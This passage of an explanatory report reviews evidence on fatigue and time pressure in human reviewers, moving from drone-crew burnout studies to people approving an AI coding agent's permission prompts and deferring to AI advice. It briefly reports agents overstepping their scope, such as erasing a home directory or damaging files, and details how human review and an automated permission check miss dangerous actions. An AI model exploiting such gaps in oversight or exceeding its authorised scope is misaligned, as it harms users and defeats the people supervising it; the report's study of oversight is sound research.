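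Drone operators were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent over two years in the unit. Each was linked to about two and a half times the risk, but after the researchers adjusted for shifts, rank, age and other factors, the ratios fell to about 1.7 and could have been due to chance. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of these factors.

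Milder symptoms were much more common, and they matter more for reviewers. Among operators who did not meet the criteria for PTSD, about a third had at least moderate trouble sleeping and 12% had at least moderate difficulty concentrating. A reviewer with these problems might never be diagnosed with a psychiatric disorder but could still miss a one-character warning in an approval prompt.

### Twelve hours at the controls

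Burnout surveys cover life in general, so they can't show how a crew member's condition changes during a shift. Scheiman and colleagues studied 72 members of a Reaper squadron, about half of its aircrew, over three days. They gave them questionnaires before and after missions and interviewed them during breaks. The squadron was short of staff and had lengthened its shifts from eight hours to twelve. Crews worked five days in a row, then had two days off, and often switched between day and night shifts.

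Many crew members were already tired when they arrived. About 40% had slept six hours or less. In laboratory experiments, sleeping that little steadily increased lapses of attention. Pilots reported being sleepy in 30% of their answers before missions and 48% afterwards. For sensor operators, the figure rose from 16% to 38%. Fewer people answered after missions, so some of the increase could reflect who was still willing to fill in a form.

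Unlike fatigue, the share of crew members who felt very or extremely stressed fell slightly, from about 13–15% before missions to 8–10% afterwards. At the end of twelve hours, pilots reported being very or extremely fatigued in 62% of their answers, but a manager who asked only about stress could have concluded that the crews were better off than before.

The researchers also asked crews to rate how well they performed at different points in a shift, on a scale from −3 (their own lowest level) to 3 (their best), with 0 as their usual level.

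| Average rating | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.06 |
| Evening shift | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.20 | −0.66 | −1.49 |

Crews on both shifts thought they were at their best about three hours in and got worse after that. Long hours of work and time awake probably both contributed. The body clock alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the shifts covered different hours of the day.

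Crew members said they gradually grew tired during quiet surveillance, when they were mostly watching people or places. This fits the vigilance decrement, although in laboratories that usually sets in much sooner. Critical moments brought a rush of adrenaline that made them feel less tired. Someone reviewing AI actions may not get that rush, because a dangerous request can look like all the others.

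The ratings don't measure how many mistakes anyone made. A skilled pilot at −1 may outperform a beginner at 3. Crews gave their general impression of each stage of a shift, so the table doesn't contain five separate measurements of performance. They knew their leaders wanted to learn about the effects of longer shifts, so anyone who disliked those shifts had a reason to describe them as harmful. But people who are chronically short of sleep tend to underestimate how impaired they are, so some crew members may have rated themselves too highly.

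In the interviews, 62% said that fatigue kept them from doing the job as well as they would like. Another 36% said it had not affected their performance, often because they had found ways to cope, such as caffeine or walking around. Scheiman and colleagues suspect that some of the 36% were doing worse than they thought. That is plausible, but the study had no performance test that could confirm it, and the researchers recommended adding such tests.

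### Do worn-down crews make more mistakes?

The burnout surveys of drone crews described here contain only self-reports, and none shows that burned-out crews missed more targets, crashed more aircraft or carried out more wrongful strikes. Air Force researchers have often assumed that burnout makes crews perform worse. Ouma and colleagues write that this "stands to reason", but their survey did not measure performance, and they acknowledge that many people with high burnout scores may still function well and be fit for duty.

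Lieutenant General Larry James of the Air Force said that pilots had made errors but that he did not think burnout had caused any of them, according to TheBlaze (2011). His opinion is weak evidence, partly because the Air Force had an interest in that answer. Accident investigators may also find it much easier to show that a pilot pressed the wrong button than that months of exhaustion made the mistake more likely.

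In 2006 Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable classified the causes of 221 American military drone mishaps and found human factors in about 60%. *Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator* cites a newer analysis in which human factors accounted for 39 of 72 accidents. But human factors can include poor training, a confusing display or bad supervision, so we can't tell from these figures how many accidents involved a tired crew.

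The evidence is somewhat better for fatigue than for burnout. Thompson and colleagues also tested Predator crews who worked shifts in 2006, and reported that their alertness, mental performance and piloting declined. This supports the Reaper crews' impression that they perform worse when tired. In 2009 Tvaryanas and Glen MacPherson reported that nearly 40% of the crew members they surveyed thought they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep while operating an armed drone. Neither result shows how often tired crews misjudge a target.

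Wrongful strikes are even harder to trace to one person's condition. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after personnel had followed the wrong car for about eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, attributed the mistake to confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for an existing belief) and poor communication. The published findings did not include crew fatigue or burnout among the causes. Many people contributed to the decision, and a survey of the crew's exhaustion could not have shown whose judgment failed or why.

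### Why the link is so hard to test

Anonymity encourages people to answer honestly, but it also prevents researchers from matching their burnout scores to their flight records. Even with matched records, serious accidents are so rare that a study of 1,000 crew members could easily miss a doubling of the risk. Suppose that 200 of them are highly exhausted, and that exhaustion doubles a person's yearly chance of contributing to a serious accident from 1% to 2%. Over a year, we would expect four of the exhausted crew members and eight of the other 800 to contribute to one. If exhaustion made no difference, there would still be about a 20% chance that at least four of those twelve people would be in the exhausted group.

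Events more frequent than accidents would make a better test. Researchers could show crews recorded missions with known targets and count both the targets they missed and the harmless people they mistook for targets. They could then compare crew members with high and low exhaustion scores on how well they tell targets from harmless people and how readily they call someone a target. An ordinary accident count does not allow this comparison.

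There is more evidence on doctors than on drone crews because hospitals can check many of the decisions doctors make. In 2018 Maria Panagioti and colleagues combined 47 studies and found that doctors with burnout had about twice the odds of being involved in patient safety incidents. But the results depended on whether doctors reported the incidents themselves or hospital systems recorded them. Doctors who feel they are doing a bad job may remember more of their mistakes or judge them more harshly, which would make burnout look more dangerous than it is.

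Amy Fahrenkopf and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2008 study of 123 trainee doctors at three American children's hospitals. They looked for medication errors in the hospitals' records and on the wards. Trainees with burnout made errors at about the same rate as the others, while depressed trainees made about six times as many. There were few errors overall, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of burnout, but it suggests that a burnout questionnaire could miss the people most likely to make mistakes.

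Severe burnout may still impair thinking. In 2022, Hanna Gavelin and colleagues combined 17 studies and found that patients with clinical burnout did moderately worse than healthy people on tests of attention and memory. These patients were ill enough to need treatment, whereas most of the drone crew members with high exhaustion scores were still working. A reviewer who reports feeling exhausted once a week may therefore not have the same difficulties as a patient.

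The Air Force has continued to survey drone crews. In *Reassessment of Occupational Health Among U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,161 operators, about 40% of those asked, about sleep, drinking and other health habits. Better evidence may come from a study of remote crews' mental health that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Another questionnaire could show whether crews' health has improved since 2012, but researchers would need to compare crews' mental health with their decisions to learn whether poor mental health makes those decisions worse.

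## What happens when people approve an AI agent's actions for hours?

The surveys of drone crews recorded how exhausted people were but not how well they made decisions. When people approve an AI agent's actions, software can log every answer, but researchers have rarely recorded how tired people were when they answered.

### How often people approve

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read and search files without asking, but a single request to fix a bug might require the user to approve a file change, a test run, the installation of a missing package and a second test run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says users make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, and Zhong and colleagues write of hundreds in one session. At 16 seconds each, the median for an ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 200 prompts would take 53 minutes.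 Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which gives them plenty of time to get used to the prompts.

People approve nearly all of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

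A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests. The rise from 93% doesn't prove that reviewers became more careless either, because the agent may have improved in the meantime or Anthropic may have counted differently.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests, so they haven't simply got used to agreeing with it. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before the work begins, and a user may reject it just to get a small change. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also oversee agents by planning with them beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. Someone who has gone through the plan carefully may feel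 safe skimming the approval prompts that follow. Skimming is safe only if the agent keeps to the plan, and the agent that erased the home directory did something no plan would have mentioned.

Many users have stopped seeing some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some class of shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because an agent can delete a folder with a Python program as easily as with a shell command. At some point, 62% of users had turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. This makes the 97% figure a little more worrying, because once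 people have exempted their routine commands, the prompts they still see should be riskier on average.

Some experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent as it runs. New users run about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often, The Decoder reports. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data that *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites.

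Zhong and colleagues' reports of damaged files show how user review can fail with or without approval prompts. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in that file. Being rested wouldn't help a reviewer who didn't open the file.

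### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the vendor was interested in their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

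Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, the second model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
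|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers would therefore have added very little to the automated check. The check alone would have let 116 dangerous commands through, and having a tester review every command as well would have reduced that to 110.

Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate did not change with session length. The early rate matters more than the decline, which news reports emphasised. If testers had kept refusing 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. The additional 36 are only about 4% of the 910 they missed.

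### How good is the automated check?

The 89% figure is also incomplete, because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic did not publish how often the check blocked harmless requests in this study. It reported in March that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

Claude Code's automated permission check makes many more mistakes when the user hasn't stated the limits of a task. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks such as clearing out old files, without saying that the agent should delete only the user's own. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond the intended limits and blocked 19 of 52 (37%) that stayed within them. The checks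 in two competing products approved 80% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the limits. When the researchers added the limits to the request and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's check approved 8% of the actions that went beyond them and blocked 2% of those that didn't.

A user who knows who owns the files could catch this kind of mistake if they read the prompt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

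The company also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

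Both figures cover only sessions that the safety systems had already flagged as suspect, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode. Engineers who work on live databases may keep manual approval because mistakes there do so much damage. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm however well they reviewed the agent's actions. The safety systems may also have flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, which would make serious ones look rarer. The comparison is some evidence that manual approval is not safer in practice, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from careless reviewing.

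### Were the testers tired?

Approval fatigue is a habit of approving actions without reading them. Despite the name, even a well-rested person can have it.

Tiredness could explain some of the fall from 17% to 5%. Answering 50 prompts at 16 seconds each would take only about 13 minutes, but testers also had to wait while the agent worked, and attention during monotonous monitoring can fade within half an hour. However, Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes, and did not report measuring sleep or alertness.

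Habit is at least as likely as fatigue to explain careless approvals. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. A habit built up over months of use could persist even when the reviewer is well rested.

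About 77% of people in this survey said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The testers were a different group, but 86% of them approved a clearly dangerous command, so people who intend to check risky requests carefully may not do so after a long run of routine prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that people review less closely as requests pile up in a session, but only as a hypothesis for others to test.

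The decline could also come from the rarity of danger. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that such expectations can form quickly. Participants in its experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects, which the available tests did not reveal, when these came straight after a visible failure. They fixed 1 of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is far from certain. But if one uneventful task is enough to make people less careful, this happens much too fast for tiredness to be the cause.

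The same participants improved during the session, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Between the halves, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed. Claude Code's testers got no such feedback, and an ordinary reviewer may not get any until something breaks.

### Why was the early rate so low?

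Testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, which tiredness can't explain unless many arrived exhausted. Some may not have understood the commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers but does not report how well they could read shell commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, six beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects and seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups are small.

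The testers also had little to lose, since the project wasn't theirs and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing important could break in an artificial environment. About 31% of the people in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more careful with prompts at work than on personal projects. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

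People with more at stake may not review an agent's actions much better. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. For most types of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved without close review more often than the others did. These are the developers' own reports, and some of the actions may have been safe enough to approve that way. Still, the results give little reason to expect that people will read the prompts just because they know the risks.

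### Different people at different stages

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people, not from tracking the same people through a session. Testers who reach 50 prompts may differ from those who don't. For instance, they may work faster and read less.

Suppose that 60% of testers are careful and refuse 25% of dangerous commands at any stage, while the other 40% are hasty and refuse 5%. Early in the session, the group refuses 17%. But careful testers read slowly, and if none of them reaches 50 prompts before the session ends, the figures from the 50th prompt onward include only hasty testers. The measured refusal rate falls to 5% even though no tester's own rate has changed.

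Real testers probably don't divide so neatly, but a weaker version of the same effect could explain part of the decline. To rule it out, researchers could randomly assign testers to see the dangerous command early or late, then look only at those who went on to answer at least 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say in its account how the vendor chose when to show the command.

### The missing false alarm rate

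Even if individual testers did change, we can't tell whether they had become worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve everything, because Anthropic has not published how many harmless prompts they refused at each stage.

Suppose that testers refused 3% of harmless prompts early in a session, the same as the overall refusal rate among Claude Code users.

| Stage of session | Catch rate | Invented false alarm rate | d′ | c |
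|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| After 50 prompts, if testers refused fewer harmless prompts | 5% | 0.5% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| After 50 prompts, if they refused as many as before | 5% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts the testers refused. If it fell from 3% to 0.5%, they could still tell dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as before but had become much more willing to approve, like our invented reviewer Ben. If it stayed at 3%, they had lost most of their ability to tell the difference, like Cleo.

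The sessions contained far more harmless prompts than dangerous ones, so records of how testers answered them could settle this fairly easily. Response times would also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who decide faster while their approval rate stays the same. A tester who approved the dangerous command in half a second probably hadn't read it, while one who studied it for 20 seconds had probably misunderstood it or thought it didn't matter.

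### When people refuse more

People supervising agents can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for an imaginary day of email and travel. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

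This group refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a false alarm rate of 5.9%. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. A single action accounted for much of what they missed. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. The group refused about 68% of the other unrequested actions.

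| Reviewers | Bad requests | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published | Unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller screen | Half | 76% | 14% | 1.8 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

Participants in Yan's study and in Hossain and colleagues' study saw bad requests much more often than the testers did, which probably kept them suspicious. They also had far fewer prompts to answer, 18 each in Yan's study and an average of 12 in the other. Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain language, so people needed no technical knowledge to see what was wrong with those actions. With so many differences, we can't say which ones matter most, but the comparison shows that people can review actions much better than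 the 13.6% result.

Results from another of Yan's groups are some evidence that the number of prompts alone doesn't explain careless approvals. These 35 people first set standing rules for types of action, such as always or never letting the assistant spend money. They mostly chose to be asked each time, but the rules still cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt.

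The comparison is imperfect because the prompts these people saw depended on the rules they had chosen, and because Yan added extra people to this group after random assignment had ended. One possible explanation is that setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

### How supervising agents feels

Many people find supervising agents tiring even though the agents save them work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written ranked highest. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

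Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't understand. The correlation was only about 0.22, and the cause could run in either direction. Heavy demands might lead people to approve code they don't understand, but developers who don't understand the code might also find every request about it more demanding.

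The best-known survey of this kind of strain, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider range of jobs. The 1,488 respondents, all US workers at large companies, answered questions about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond what they could cope with. Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and slower decisions. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

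According to Fortune (2026), workers whose AI tasks required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. But this oversight included reading and interpreting AI-written text, so the figures aren't specific to approval prompts. ITPro reports that 26% of people in marketing had experienced "brain fry", compared with 18% in software engineering. Few marketing staff spend much of their time approving shell commands, so other work with AI must cause much of the strain.

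The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* claims that brain fry, which it describes as acute mental fatigue, causes 39% more major errors. The survey can't show that, because a very heavy workload could cause both the fatigue and the errors. It also relied on self-reports, and people who feel overwhelmed may remember more of their mistakes, as doctors with burnout might. The same source reports that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. Because brain fry is described as acute, it is closer to the effect of long work on one task than to burnout, though brain fry and burnout could easily occur together.

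According to O'Reilly, the programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than four or five hours a day. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week, or four hours per working day, so many of them probably exceed this limit. The limit is Yegge's own judgement and isn't based on when people start missing dangerous actions.

Surveys of strain might pick out the wrong reviewers, because reading every command takes effort while approving it unread takes almost none. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one practitioner described working harder with AI because they were accountable for its output and had to check it line by line. That person would probably report more mental effort than a tester who approved a dangerous command without a second look, and would probably catch more problems. A drop in complaints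 of brain fry at a company could mean that reviewers have a more manageable load or that they have stopped reading the prompts.

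## Do stress and time pressure make people defer to the machine?

An approval prompt usually waits until someone answers it, so the people who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code could have taken longer. Other reviewers face a deadline or a queue, and hurrying makes people less accurate in most tasks. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was mostly moving. With no deadline, they typically took 1.19 seconds and were right 86.8% of the time. With a heavy penalty for taking longer than 1.4 seconds, they typically took 0.70 seconds and were right 77.8% of the time.

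A hurried reviewer is deferring to the machine if their extra mistakes go in whichever direction the machine proposed. A reviewer who only became less accurate would approve more dangerous actions and also refuse more harmless ones. A psychological model of decision-making explains why a deadline could make reviewers defer.

### How a deadline strengthens a first impression

In an evidence accumulation model, each piece of evidence moves a running total towards one answer or the other, and the person decides when the total reaches a threshold. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies that applied these models to realistic tasks such as air-traffic control and medical diagnosis. In every study that increased time pressure, people lowered their thresholds and so decided on less evidence.

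The total starts closer to one threshold when someone already expects that answer, and a visible recommendation can create that expectation. Boag and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified images of cells after seeing a cue that named the right diagnosis 65% of the time. The cue shifted their starting point towards the diagnosis it named. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* likewise found that AI recommendations changed people's criterion without reliably changing d′.

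A head start matters more when the threshold is low, because it covers a larger part of the distance. We can calculate how much more with a formula from Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*. Suppose our engineer measures evidence as the natural logarithm of the odds that an action is dangerous. The engineer refuses when the total reaches θ and approves when it reaches −θ. The agent's reassuring description moves the starting point a distance b towards approval. If the action is in fact dangerous,

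$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{1 - e^{-(\theta - b)}}{1 - e^{-2\theta}}$$

An unhurried engineer might wait to be 95% sure before answering (θ = 3), while a hurried one might answer once 82% sure (θ = 1.5). Suppose both start out 73% sure that the action is harmless because of its description (b = 1).

| Invented engineer | Dangerous actions refused, no description | Dangerous actions refused, with description | Harmless actions approved, no description | Harmless actions approved, with description |
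|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 95% | 87% | 95% | 98% |
| Hurried | 82% | 41% | 82% | 97% |

Hurrying alone raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 5% to 18%, the description alone raises it to 13%, and the two together raise it to 59%.

Starting from the description can still make sense. If 73% of such actions really are harmless, the hurried engineer is right 82% of the time with or without the description, and needs only about half as long with it. But the description changes which actions the engineer gets wrong. Most of the mistakes are now dangerous actions that the engineer approved, whereas without the description the mistakes are spread evenly.

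Real reviews don't follow the formula exactly. Boag and colleagues report that these models fit decisions lasting two to ten seconds, but a longer decision may involve several stages. For instance, reading a command and then checking who owns a file is probably not one steady build-up of evidence.

There is some direct evidence that first impressions matter more under a deadline. In *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement*, people chose between abstract images after seeing pictures of faces or food. The pictures influenced their choices under a deadline but had no significant effect when they could take their time. Linn and colleagues show mathematically that in a large group, the people with the strongest initial leanings decide first and follow those leanings whatever the truth is, while the last to decide choose as if they had started with no leaning. *Hitting probabilities for fast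 stochastic search* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about one person with an extremely tight deadline.

Time pressure may also bias people toward caution. Boag and colleagues report that people doing air-traffic control are more likely under time pressure to judge that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. They raise more false alarms as a result, but a false alarm is far less harmful than a collision. A reviewer who expects more blame for a disaster than for a delay might likewise refuse more actions when rushed.

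### AI advice against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked online volunteers to use sets of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as the AI when it did not recommend the best medicine.

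In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw no timers. The others saw one timer for the whole session and another that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

| Help from the AI system | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Poor advice accepted, no timers | Poor advice accepted, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
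| Advice shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The accuracy score gives half credit for choosing the second-best medicine. People who saw the advice from the start took 76 seconds per puzzle without timers and 41 seconds with them. They accepted much more of the poor advice when rushed, but still did far better than rushed people who had no advice. Because most of the advice in this task was good, relying on the AI system was a reasonable way to cope with the deadline. It would be a bad way to review an agent's actions if one of the agent's few mistakes could erase someone's files.

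An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, gave a less clear result. They accepted poor advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference may have been small because people who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, time pressure could affect their decisions even after it ends.

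Experts also give AI advice more weight when they are rushed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An AI estimate ten percentage points higher was associated with a final answer about 4.1 points higher without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it.

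But giving the AI system's estimates more weight did not make participants abandon correct judgments more often. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. Participants abandoned a correct judgment for the AI system's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. In these cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

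These numbers are small, so a rise from 7% to about 11% could have escaped notice. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including those where the AI system was right. It would be higher as a share of the AI system's mistakes, which is a more relevant measure for a reviewer. However, some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice. Participants never repeated the task without AI, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

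Time pressure also changes how programmers use AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, hired 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. From recordings of the developers' screens and keystrokes, a language model estimated how many steps each job would have taken without AI. The score is the share of those steps that the tools saved:

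$$\text{offloading score} = \frac{m - n}{m}$$

Here m is the estimated number of steps without AI and n is the number the developer took. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. At those averages, a job that would have taken 20 steps without AI took about 11 in the one-hour group and 14 in the four-hour group. Developers in the one-hour group also reused more of the AI's output directly.

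The two groups rated their mental workload almost the same, at 3.63 and 3.56. The offloading score doesn't show whether the rushed developers accepted more faulty code, because they may have handed over routine work that the AI did well.

Some experiments have found that time pressure makes people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues, who varied two time limits separately. Giving people less time to study a problem before answering did not consistently make them rely more on the AI system. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less. This makes sense if people have already chosen an answer, because with little time to consider the advice, they would keep their first answer. At an approval prompt, people see the agent's proposal before forming their own answer, so the closer comparison is the puzzles where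 Swaroop and colleagues showed advice from the start.

### When taking longer doesn't help

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that even careful people with plenty of time can miss the machine's mistakes. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a made-up disease in virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI system that misdiagnosed 12 of the 40 images. The low-stakes group heard that the disease was mild and that good work would earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group heard that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

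The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis once they had AI advice, but they accepted more of the AI system's wrong diagnoses and were no more accurate overall. When participants' first answer was right and the AI system was wrong, the typical low-stakes participant kept that answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% for the typical high-stakes participant. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

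In Johnson's low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that people would keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, taking longer made almost no difference to the estimated odds (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.99). Johnson concludes that people under higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates suggest only that deliberating longer didn't help them. People also chose how long to take and probably spent longer on the images they found hardest, which may have affected these estimates.

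Higher stakes can also improve decisions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake answered correctly more often when they had AI advice, including in an experiment with 853 participants. They were also more willing to say they didn't know, and they asked for AI advice much less when it was optional. Johnson suggests that the creatures were complicated enough to make people doubt their own judgments. Perhaps extra motivation helps only when people have some way to check an answer.

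Evidence accumulation models suggest another reason extra time sometimes fails to help. *Idiosyncratic choice bias in decision tasks naturally emerges from neuronal network dynamics* (2018) notes that a higher threshold, meaning more evidence is needed before deciding, reduces the effect of a starting bias but increases the effect of a bias in the evidence itself. More reading will usually correct a reviewer who starts out expecting the action to be safe but reads each new fact fairly. It could make things worse if the agent's description makes each new fact look more innocent than it is.

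Machine advice seems able to change how people take in evidence. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would pass too close to each other, with or without an aid that was right 90% of the time. The aid's advice slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. This gave people some protection against wrong advice, because they still had to get enough evidence from the aircraft before choosing either answer. But *Automated decision aids* reports that people counted a highly reliable aid's advice directly as evidence, and treated a less reliable aid more like an adviser. People may come to treat an agent whose requests are nearly always harmless like the highly reliable aid.

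Studies outside the air-traffic laboratory fit this account. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers from a language model and told them the model was usually but not always right. After researching the questions online, people became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI system's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not reliably improve on questions the AI system got wrong.

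### Acute stress in the laboratory

A countdown doesn't necessarily frighten people, so experiments on time pressure are weak evidence about the effects of stress. Because combat surveys can't isolate those effects, researchers randomly assign volunteers to either a stressful task or a similar one that isn't stressful.

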